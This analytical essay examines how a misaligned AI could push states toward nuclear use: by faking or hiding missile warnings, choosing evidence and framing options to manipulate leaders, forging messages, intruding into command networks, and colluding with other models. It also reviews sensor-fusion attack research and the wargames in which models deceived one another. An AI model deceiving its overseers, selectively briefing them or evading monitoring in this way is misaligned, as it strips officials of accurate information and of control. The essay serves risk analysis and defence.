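The same calculation also shows the effect of suppressing real warnings. With the original sensor, an hour without a warning during the crisis leaves about a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way. If a deceiver hid half of all attacks, that chance would be about 1 in 2,000, or fifty times higher. The screen would look the same, so nobody would have a reason to call a conference.

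A misaligned AI could also influence how likely officers think an attack is before any alarm occurs. In a 2025 joint report, SCSP (an American policy organisation) and CETaS (a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute) assessed how well current AI can judge geopolitical events and how governments might use it for strategic warning. An AI that exaggerated a rival's hostility in such assessments would make a later alarm more believable without altering any sensor data. If the same AI also helped to interpret the sensor data, officers might treat its two outputs as independent evidence.

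### The case for AI in warning

AI could make accidental false alarms much rarer. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and software that would detect sensor faults by looking for unusual patterns in the readings. The second kind would probably have rejected the random twos of June 1980 at once.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks because it can process so much data so quickly. Missed attacks matter for deterrence because a state that expects its missiles to go unnoticed may think a first strike is more likely to succeed.

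Speed is the other attraction, especially where missiles have a short distance to fly. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that during the fighting with India in May 2025 his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Officers could hardly telephone several radar sites in that time. Software could compare data from all of them, but nobody would have time to check its results.

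AI might also help to expose false signals and altered data, provided the AI itself is reliable. A program that monitored every sensor at once could detect that a reported missile was missing from a radar's data, or that two supposedly separate reports shared an origin.

### A single point through which the evidence passes

The argument against relying on AI fusion is that all the evidence might have to pass through one piece of software. In November 1979, officers discovered that an apparent attack was false because some sensor data reached them by links that bypassed NORAD's computers. If a fusion system replaced those links, an error inside it would appear on every screen, so comparing screens would not reveal it.

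A more accurate warning system could make this worse, because officials would trust its alarms more and a hidden deceiver could exploit that trust. Suppose that AI cut the accidental false-alarm rate in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Officials in a crisis would then be 99% confident that an alarm was real, and rightly so if nobody was deceiving them. But if a hidden deceiver caused a false alarm in one hour out of 100, the true chance that an alarm was real would be only about 9%.

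Training is another weakness. With no real nuclear attacks to learn from, developers would need synthetic data, which algorithms create to simulate events that have not happened. Whoever produces this data helps decide what the system will recognise as an attack. A specialist interviewed by Shaw and colleagues urged great care in making and testing it. Su and colleagues warn that a cyber operation could deliberately corrupt training data, and that the opacity of AI systems could then lead to dangerous decisions.

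The US Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for software to combine missile-threat data, addresses some of these concerns. It requires transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of information came from. Suppliers must also document their algorithms, models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. An analyst who could trace an alert to a particular radar would have a good chance of catching a misleading summary.

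A provenance record is less useful if the suspect system writes it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method of accident analysis to systems that contain AI, and covers the possibility that an AI avoids oversight by manipulating the information its human controllers receive about it. A separate program would therefore have to keep the record, and analysts would need a way to see the sensor data without going through the AI.

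The public call lists no test against deliberately falsified sensor data. It includes a request for good performance when data are degraded, but deliberate deception is a different problem. Companies that reach the next stage will receive more detailed requirements, which may include a test against falsified data.

Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on each warning. This should filter out errors that only one model makes, such as an invented detail. It would protect much less against corrupted data that all the models had learned from, or an altered feed that they all received. Misaligned models might also cooperate, as the OpenAI agents did through their improvised message board.

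These arguments are compatible. An AI adds a check if it works beside the existing displays and officers keep their direct links to the sensors, but it removes several checks if it replaces those links. Replacing them would be cheaper and faster, and after some years without a serious mistake, the direct links could look like an unnecessary expense. Officers could also stop using them long before anyone removed them.

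Neither arrangement seems imminent for nuclear warning. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the new early-warning systems that China and India are pursuing.

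### Research on deceiving fusion models

An adversarial input is data that someone has altered or staged to make an AI model produce errors. Most public research on sensor fusion concerns self-driving cars, which combine cameras with radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). This research tests the belief that several kinds of sensor are hard to deceive at once, which is also important in nuclear warning.

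*SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, found that researchers commonly regard cross-checking sensors as a reliable defence, but that this assumes some of the sensors remain trustworthy. It also describes studies in which attackers succeeded without deceiving most of the sensors, because the program combining their readings relied heavily on one. For example, in a system that uses three instruments to estimate a device's tilt, false signals to a single instrument could change the estimate.

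A deceiver could also make two sensors agree on false data. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) designed an attack that makes a car's camera and lidar report the same nonexistent object at the same place. The attack targets the fusion step, which combines data from both sensors and is supposed to protect the car when one fails. They simulated the effects by inserting matching false data into the two streams, and did not build the equipment needed for an attack on the road.

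*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) reviewed 48 papers on attacks against the perception systems of autonomous vehicles. In one, a 2021 study, Cao and colleagues made physical objects that both cameras and lidar failed to detect. The attack required no access to the car's computers. Another paper, *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024), concludes that combining data from different sensors is not enough protection.

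*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares how five fusion models respond to eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar. All are "black-box" attacks, which do not require knowing how the model works inside. Each test corrupts only one sensor, to measure how much protection the other provides.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists several defences: training on adversarial examples, screening inputs, and certified defences, which mathematically guarantee a model's answer as long as the manipulation stays within a stated limit. Certified defences help against small changes to an image, but they guarantee nothing against a deceiver who can exceed the limit. The survey also notes that fusing data from different sensors adds places to attack, such as the step that aligns the data.

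These studies are good evidence that sensor fusion does not automatically make a system secure, but weak evidence about how easily anyone could deceive a nuclear warning system. Researchers can buy the same sensors as a carmaker and test an attack thousands of times, whereas missile warning systems use secret software and sensors thousands of kilometres apart, some of them in orbit. Staging a convincing missile launch for an infrared satellite would be far harder than deceiving a car's camera. Officers also have minutes to question a result, while a car has a fraction of a second.

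The nuclear case may be worse in one respect, because developers of warning software have no real attack to compare with a false one, while carmakers can learn from millions of hours of real driving. An AI that already controlled the fusion step would not need adversarial inputs, because it could misreport accurate data.

### How little is public

Outsiders cannot tell how many independent routes connect a modern warning sensor to the officers who assess an attack. One of the better sources on the American system is a Strategic Command instruction from about 2011. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). He thinks the system's main design still holds, but warns that newer procedures and computers may have replaced those the instruction describes.

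Even the people in charge may find the wider system hard to understand. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes General John Hyten, who told Congress in 2019, when he headed Strategic Command, that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force but could not effectively explain why the system worked so well. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyzes covers weapons and the transmission of orders, not warning sensors. For some radio links, it rates 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable. Hayes found no equally clear public method for assessing the reliability of AI in nuclear command.

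Secrecy also makes deception harder, because a deceiver would need to know which sensors matter most and what the officers expect to see. An AI working inside the system would find this out more easily. It might learn a lot from ordinary exercises, which show how officers respond to different warnings and which checks they make first.

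## Manipulating leaders and their advisers in a crisis

Falsifying sensor data requires access to a protected system, but the people who act on the data are easier to reach. They read email, answer telephones and use AI tools for ordinary office work. Where one leader has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, changing the mind of that leader or a few trusted advisers could affect the decision. A misaligned AI might try to do this by forging messages, slanting its advice, or slowly influencing the staff who brief the leader.

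### Manipulation, persuasion and error

Manipulation is influence that depends on the target not understanding how it works. Suppose an AI adviser tells a defence minister that a rival's missile brigade has left its base. If the AI reports this because it is the best evidence of what the rival is doing, that is honest persuasion, even if the minister becomes more willing to strike. If the AI has confused the brigade with another one, it has made an honest error. But if the brigade leaves its base every October for an exercise, and the AI omits this because it would reassure the minister, the AI is manipulating the minister even though everything it reported is true.

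A rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would last once the person understood how it worked. A minister would still think the brigade mattered after learning why an honest adviser had mentioned it, but not after learning about the omitted exercise.

Under this test, a system manipulates its readers if it chooses statements for their effect on those readers, regardless of whether they leave an accurate picture. Applying the test doesn't require deciding whether software has intentions. A system that exaggerated threats to earn higher ratings would be manipulating its readers, even if nobody had designed it to. To tell manipulation from error, an investigator would need to compare many briefings and see whether their omissions all favored the same conclusion.

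### Forged messages and media

A deepfake is a realistic but false video, image or recording, usually made with AI. Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) gives two wartime examples. In 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another fake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted Russian state television to declare a full mobilisation. Dumbacher warns that, in a more extreme case, a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy's first strike had begun.

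Both fakes were aimed at the public, which cannot check claims against satellite images or through ambassadors as governments can. Impersonations aimed at officials are closer to the nuclear case, and the most alarming one did not involve AI. In November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert. American diplomats asked Mukherjee about the call and learned that he had not made it. Pakistani officials at first insisted that the call was genuine.

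The hoax was convincing at first because an Indian threat was plausible that week, but it failed because people could check it through another channel. More recent impersonators have had better technology but less success. In September 2024 someone used a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, to hold a video call with the US senator Ben Cardin. The face and voice seemed right, but Cardin became suspicious when the caller began asking about American politics, and he ended the call. In 2025 an impostor imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempt had failed.

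These cases suggest that imitating the voice is now the easiest part of an impersonation. The impostor must also know what the real person would say, choose a moment when the message is believable, and hope that nobody calls back on a known number. An advanced general AI might be good at choosing the words and the moment, but it could prevent the call back only if it also controlled the telephone line or convinced the target that there was no time. A forged voice would not provide the codes that a launch order requires, so its most likely use is to make a leader more fearful or to waste minutes that officials need for checking.

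Forgery can also discredit genuine messages. If a rival's leader telephones to say that a missile launch was an accident, a government that has received several convincing fakes that week might not believe the call. An AI that wanted a crisis to continue could find it easier to spread this kind of doubt than to impersonate a head of state successfully.

### An adviser that chooses the evidence

An AI that already summarises intelligence for senior officials needs no forgeries. It can influence them through its choice of what to include.

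Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival is preparing to attack. Ten reports arrive. Five are each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not, and the other five are each half as likely. By Bayes' rule, a report of the first kind doubles the odds of an attack and a report of the second kind halves them. If *k* reports point towards an attack and *m* point away from it, then

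new odds = old odds × 2^(*k* − *m*).

A leader who sees all ten reports should still put the chance of an attack at 1%, but one who sees only the five alarming ones should multiply the odds by 32, which raises the chance to about 24%. The numbers are invented and real reports would rarely be so independent, but the leader in this example has reasoned correctly from true statements and reached a badly wrong conclusion. Leaders can defend against this by finding out what the adviser left out. A leader who knew that the AI always selected five alarming reports would learn almost nothing from receiving them.

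The way an adviser presents options can have a similar effect. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article on the psychology of nuclear strategy. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. The options were to continue the war or to end it sooner, sparing American troops, with a nuclear strike on a city. In the version where the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% of participants supported it, compared with 27.6% in the version where it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

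Later in the study, participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike, which would kill two million people, fell to 5.1%. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike, which looked moderate next to the larger one.

These participants knew the expected death tolls, and nobody lied to them. An AI that drafted a president's options could therefore make a nuclear strike more attractive by adding a worse one to the list. Human officials have long known this tactic, and Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs about advisers who offer a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender so that the leader picks the middle one.

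Slovic and Lin also describe how one urgent goal, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, tends to crowd out everything else. The long-term effects of a nuclear war, including ruined harvests and mass displacement, are harder to picture and easier to neglect. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI would not be enough to ensure that leaders gave suffering its proper weight. A misaligned AI could deliberately produce the same distortions by describing the soldiers in detail while reporting only the number of civilians.

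The survey's participants had no military aides, lawyers or allies to argue with them, and their answers had no real consequences. Real leaders usually hear from several people who disagree, which is the best protection against slanted advice. That protection weakens if those people all consult the same software. Dumbacher notes that the US Department of Defense introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, in December 2025. If an AI on a shared platform slanted its summaries, separate offices could reach the same wrong view and treat their agreement as confirmation.

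### What persuasion experiments have measured

In most research on AI persuasion, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk with a chatbot that argues one side, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by about 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants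 still showed roughly 40% of the original effect.

The models persuaded people best by making many factual claims. Instructions to provide evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The most persuasive combinations were also less accurate, and nearly 30% of their factual claims were wrong. But when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. This fits the example of the ten reports, since an AI with plenty of true material to choose from has little need to lie.

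Fears about AI manipulation often concern messages tailored to one person's weaknesses, but the evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive is mixed. For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Without the details, it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues used a far larger sample and found that tailoring added less than half a point on average. Neither study tested the kind of personal knowledge an intelligence service might hold, such as a secret debt or an old grievance with a colleague.

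The human opponents in the Salvi experiment were ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI by 4.6 points more. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

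When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12, so its advantage seems to come from the quantity of argument it can deliver. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and participants who had heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

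The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, which is longer than a US president might have to decide after a missile warning. An AI that persuades by presenting a large amount of information would have little opportunity to do so in that time. It would have far more opportunity in a crisis that lasts for days, and with staff whose jobs involve reading long documents.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. How much a conversation changes someone's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed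 behaviour most.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | AI conversation against no persuasion | Almost 12 points out of 100 for one GPT-4o version |
| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | 900 | GPT-4 with personal details against a human | AI more persuasive in 64.4% of debates without a tie |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), debaters | 6,923, in four experiments | AI against elite debaters | AI ahead by 4.6 points |
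| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), actions | 14,779, in two experiments | AI persuasion on real actions | 19.7 percentage points more petition signing |

### Slow influence on the people who brief

A leader may never use an AI tool, but the staff who prepare the briefings probably will. An AI that worked with an analyst every day could nudge the analyst's view of a rival for months before any crisis. (Approaching a rival's intelligence service under a false persona is a different operation, aimed at provoking conflict between states.)

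*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a surprisingly reassuring result from the best test of slow, hidden influence. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to spend the next eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

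Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the targeted users still never saw a mention. If the whole effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from the other 60%, the average effect among them was about 0.057 (0.034 ÷ 0.6). That is still about a sixth of the effect of an open conversation, so a passing remark also seems to be much weaker than a sustained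 argument.

Unlike a voter planning a holiday, an analyst who studies a rival's missile forces deals with the subject at issue every day. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore more relevant to the analyst. They paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced view. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in one analyst, but it might shift the official estimate of a rival's intentions if a whole department used the same tool.

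Specialists should be harder to persuade than voters, since they know the subject and have colleagues who will question an odd conclusion. A long campaign also leaves more evidence than a single forged phone call, because an auditor could compare months of the AI's summaries with the original reports.

### Automation bias

Persuasion experiments test whether people change their minds after an argument. A misaligned AI would also benefit from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. This bias would make people more likely to accept the AI's misleading advice even without an argument, just as it makes them more likely to accept a faulty system's errors.

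The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 looks like an example. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls it a textbook case and adds that military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. But the evidence is thin. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and Keating acknowledges that the public does not know exactly how the analyst used the AI. The analyst might have trusted a wrong answer, asked a bad question or misread a good answer.

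Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs crisis simulations at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

In a more systematic example from the war in Gaza, Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time. The soldiers were fighting a war under orders and time limits, so their behaviour may reflect what their commanders demanded as much as what they believed about the system.

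Controlled experiments can separate these causes, and not all of them show blind trust. In a study published in 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. They may have been unusually wary because there was a scandal in the news at the time about a government algorithm that had wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud.

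In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to warfare, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and those who knew more struck a better balance. The participants were members of the public, but if military officers behave the same way, a short training course could make them more vulnerable than no course at all.

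Few studies involve people closer to nuclear decisions. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Such an exercise can suggest where human and machine biases might reinforce each other, but it cannot measure how often officers would accept a false assessment.

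### Models playing leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the King's College London study that Singer was responding to, instead had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

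The 95% figure in the headlines is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one designed for the battlefield. It doesn't mean that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions, or that 95% of the games ended in all-out war. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95% of games.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, but the game's simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. Payne counts both as strategic wars by GPT-5.2, so some of the tactical nuclear uses may also have been accidents.

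The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne calls this somewhat alarming, and says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

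The experiment is weak evidence about manipulation because the models played the leaders and made the decisions themselves, so there was nobody to manipulate. How recklessly or cautiously a model acts as president in a game also doesn't reliably show how careful it would be as an adviser or how well it could lie.

The models deceived one another. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle range of escalation it went beyond its announcement 70% of the time. Nobody had told Claude to build trust and then exploit it. But it was deceiving other models, in a game whose design encouraged bluffing, while playing a leader who wanted to win. These results don't show that an AI would deceive the people it works for, or that those people would believe it.

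The results are more useful as a warning that an aggressive AI adviser could push a government towards escalation without trying to mislead anyone. Payne cites earlier work in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and to national security experts, and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

### Whether a leader would listen

In an AI Frontiers essay, Singer argues that people who fear the influence of AI advice misjudge politicians. He thinks leaders would not blindly follow a machine "contrary to their own judgment", because people who reach high office are usually self-confident. He says no president would let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. He also cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

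Singer is probably right about open disagreement. A president who believed a warning was false would very likely ignore an AI that recommended a launch. Some commanders may be more open to an AI's advice. Al-Sibai, in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, quotes Schneider as saying that she had heard senior commanders ask for a system that would tell them the solution in a crisis, based on an AI's reading of past war games. But commanders who want a recommendation may still reject one they dislike.

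The main reply to Singer is that an AI can manipulate leaders who still use their own judgement, by changing the information they base it on. A leader who sees five alarming reports and never learns of the five reassuring ones will make a decision that feels entirely independent. The AI need not recommend anything, and its name may not appear on the briefing. Distrust of AI gives little protection to a leader who thinks the briefing came from a trusted member of staff.

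Confidence may even make the problem worse. In a Texas National Security Review article on authoritarian leaders, McDermott (2026) lists overconfidence among the biases that affect their decisions, along with the illusion of validity, the tendency to feel certain because the evidence fits together neatly. A manipulative adviser could supply such evidence. Singer himself notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised, and that President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI that drafted the first briefing would have some control over which ideas leaders heard first.

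His objection does point to a limit on what manipulation can achieve. It is easier to strengthen a belief a leader already leans towards than to install a new one. An AI would have most influence over a leader who already suspected an attack, and little over one who thought the idea absurd. It would also have to work out which kind of leader it was dealing with.

### From a survey answer to a nuclear order

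No experiment has come close to testing whether an AI could move a leader to use nuclear weapons. A shift of 12 points on a survey is large by the standards of political campaigns, but its effect on a decision depends on the person's starting point. Suppose a leader would order a strike only if at least 90% sure that an attack was under way. A 12-point shift could lead to a strike if the leader started at 85% sure, but not at 20%. Small effects therefore matter mainly when other events have already brought a leader close to the decision. This example concerns belief in a fact, however, which may not respond to argument in the same way as opinions about policy.

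Survey participants also have no reason to resist, since they lose nothing if they are wrong, hear only one side, and nobody interrupts. A leader considering a nuclear strike would know that a mistake could kill millions of people, including his or her own family, and would normally have advisers who feared the same thing. Participants in the debater experiments had volunteered to talk with a stranger. The researchers warn that AI's advantage may not extend to competition with people the audience already knows and trusts, and a president's closest advisers fit that description.

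Other differences favour the AI. Many leaders have already accepted that they would retaliate against a nuclear attack, so the AI would need to convince them only that an attack has begun or soon will, not that nuclear war is good. Experiments also report averages over thousands of people, whereas an AI with access to several governments might wait years for a moment when one leader is badly advised and easier to mislead.

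Researchers could safely learn more about this kind of manipulation by running a crisis game with serving officers and officials. Half of the teams would have an AI adviser secretly instructed to make an attack seem likelier than the evidence suggests. It would be more useful to measure how often and how quickly teams noticed the manipulation than whether they chose to launch nuclear weapons in the game.

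## Intrusion into command networks and the limits of air gaps

A misaligned AI that could not sway a leader might still break into the computers and links that carry orders, warnings and status reports. After such an intrusion (any unauthorised entry into a computer system), the AI could try to send a false launch order, block genuine messages or steal information. A false order is the most frightening effect an intrusion could have, but the least plausible. An intrusion could also affect nuclear use simply because someone discovers it and mistakes it for the start of an attack.

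### A false launch order

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* repeats a story that a screening of the film prompted President Reagan to draw up the first executive order on government cybersecurity.

Bruce Blair wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found an electronic back door into the Navy radio network that carries launch orders to submarines. He feared that outsiders could have used it to insert their own order. The Navy then changed the way submarine crews confirm an unexpected order. There is no public evidence that anyone used the back door.

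If Blair was right, an intruder might be able to reach a transmitter. But crews compare the code in a launch order with one in their safe, so the intruder would also need a valid code. It would have to steal one from a command centre and use it before anyone noticed. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the details of the codes and networks are secret. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone has come close to doing it.

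### Blocked communications

An intruder could block a message without having a code. In October 2010, launch officers at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based force, for most of an hour. The cause was a badly seated circuit card, not an intruder, and the Air Force said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles.

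In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton, a physicist who co-directs nuclear policy research at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks it fanciful that a cyber "kill switch" could permanently shut down a state's nuclear command. Given enough time, the state could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to use its weapons, so the attacker would at best have a "pause button". Nuclear-armed states probably run several overlapping command systems, so some forces would be out of contact for longer than others.

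The effect of a pause in communications depends on how long the state can wait. A president who is prepared to absorb an attack before responding loses little if the links fail for an hour. But one who wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive could lose those missiles if the links fail for 15 minutes.

A pause might prevent a launch, but it could also help cause one if a leader who had lost contact with the missiles thought an attack had begun. Acton warns that states worried about losing their links may predelegate, which means authorizing lower-ranking officers to launch if they lose touch with the leadership. An officer might then mistake a local communications failure for an attack. An AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear use by convincing a state that its links were unreliable, without cutting any of them.

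### Stolen knowledge

Some military secrets are available only from inside a rival's computers. Acton gives the example of the locations of mobile missile launchers. No practical fleet of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously, but a spy in the right network might be able to follow the launchers all the time. States can defend themselves by not recording the launchers' exact locations or by planting false ones.

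Knowledge of this kind makes the other pathways easier, although it cannot launch a weapon by itself. To fake a warning, an AI would need to know which sensors the officers check first, and to forge a message, it would need to know whom the leader trusts.

Much of this information is available without an intrusion. One specialist told Shaw and colleagues, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Shaw and colleagues describe the "digital exhaust" people leave behind when they use phones and apps. A smartphone can exchange up to 200 data fields with a cell tower, and data brokers sell some of the data that the phone network and apps collect.

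Shaw and colleagues contrast this with one author's father, an Air Force meteorologist who went to work in Montana in 1969. He usually had less than $10 in his wallet and placed at most one catalogue order a year. Foreign spies would have learned little about him from a distance, whereas an officer with his job today probably carries a phone full of apps.

Theft of knowledge is the most plausible of the four effects. States already spy on one another's forces, and an AI could collect much of what it needed from commercial data.

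### An intrusion that someone discovers

Attackers usually have to enter and study a network before they can damage it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that the network's operators often cannot tell this preparation from ordinary spying. A state that found an intruder during a crisis might fear an imminent attack and decide to use force first. Analysts worry most about a state finding an intruder in its nuclear command network.

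Acton explains that this mistake is easier to make with computers than with aircraft or ships. Specialists need time to work out what malicious software does, and leaders may have to decide before they finish. Even if the specialists are sure that the software can only collect information, the security gap that let it in could also let in destructive software.

The danger may not require an actual intrusion. A state that doubts it could detect a sophisticated cyberattack might conclude, without any evidence, that it was under attack. When equipment fails, the people responsible for maintaining it also have a motive to blame an enemy.

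An AI needs less skill to produce this effect than to produce any of the others, because its intrusion only has to be detected. The AI might have entered the network for a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as a search for computing power.

Whether discovery would lead to nuclear use is much less certain. Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues tested this with a war game of 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Fear about weaknesses in their own command networks gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Players who had a way into the other side's network were the greater danger, because they became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Weaknesses also encouraged some players to delegate launch authority in advance or turn to automation. The players were not leaders in a real crisis, but their behavior is better evidence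 than intuition, and it goes against the simple worry that a state would strike first because it feared its network was compromised.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, describes current understanding of the subject as "rife with contradictory suppositions". No state is publicly known to have found an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis.

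### Entanglement

Many networks serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces, although the argument so far has assumed that each serves only one. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses the word "entanglement" for the ways in which these forces affect each other. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles and also alert defences against conventional ones. Russian warning radars also track objects in space. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that a US Air Force think tank had warned about this mingling.

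Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war. To help its conventional missiles reach an American airbase, China disables a satellite that would have alerted the base's defences. The satellite is also part of the system that warns the United States of a nuclear attack, so officials in Washington who see that it is lost may conclude that such an attack is coming. Acton and colleagues call this misinterpreted warning.

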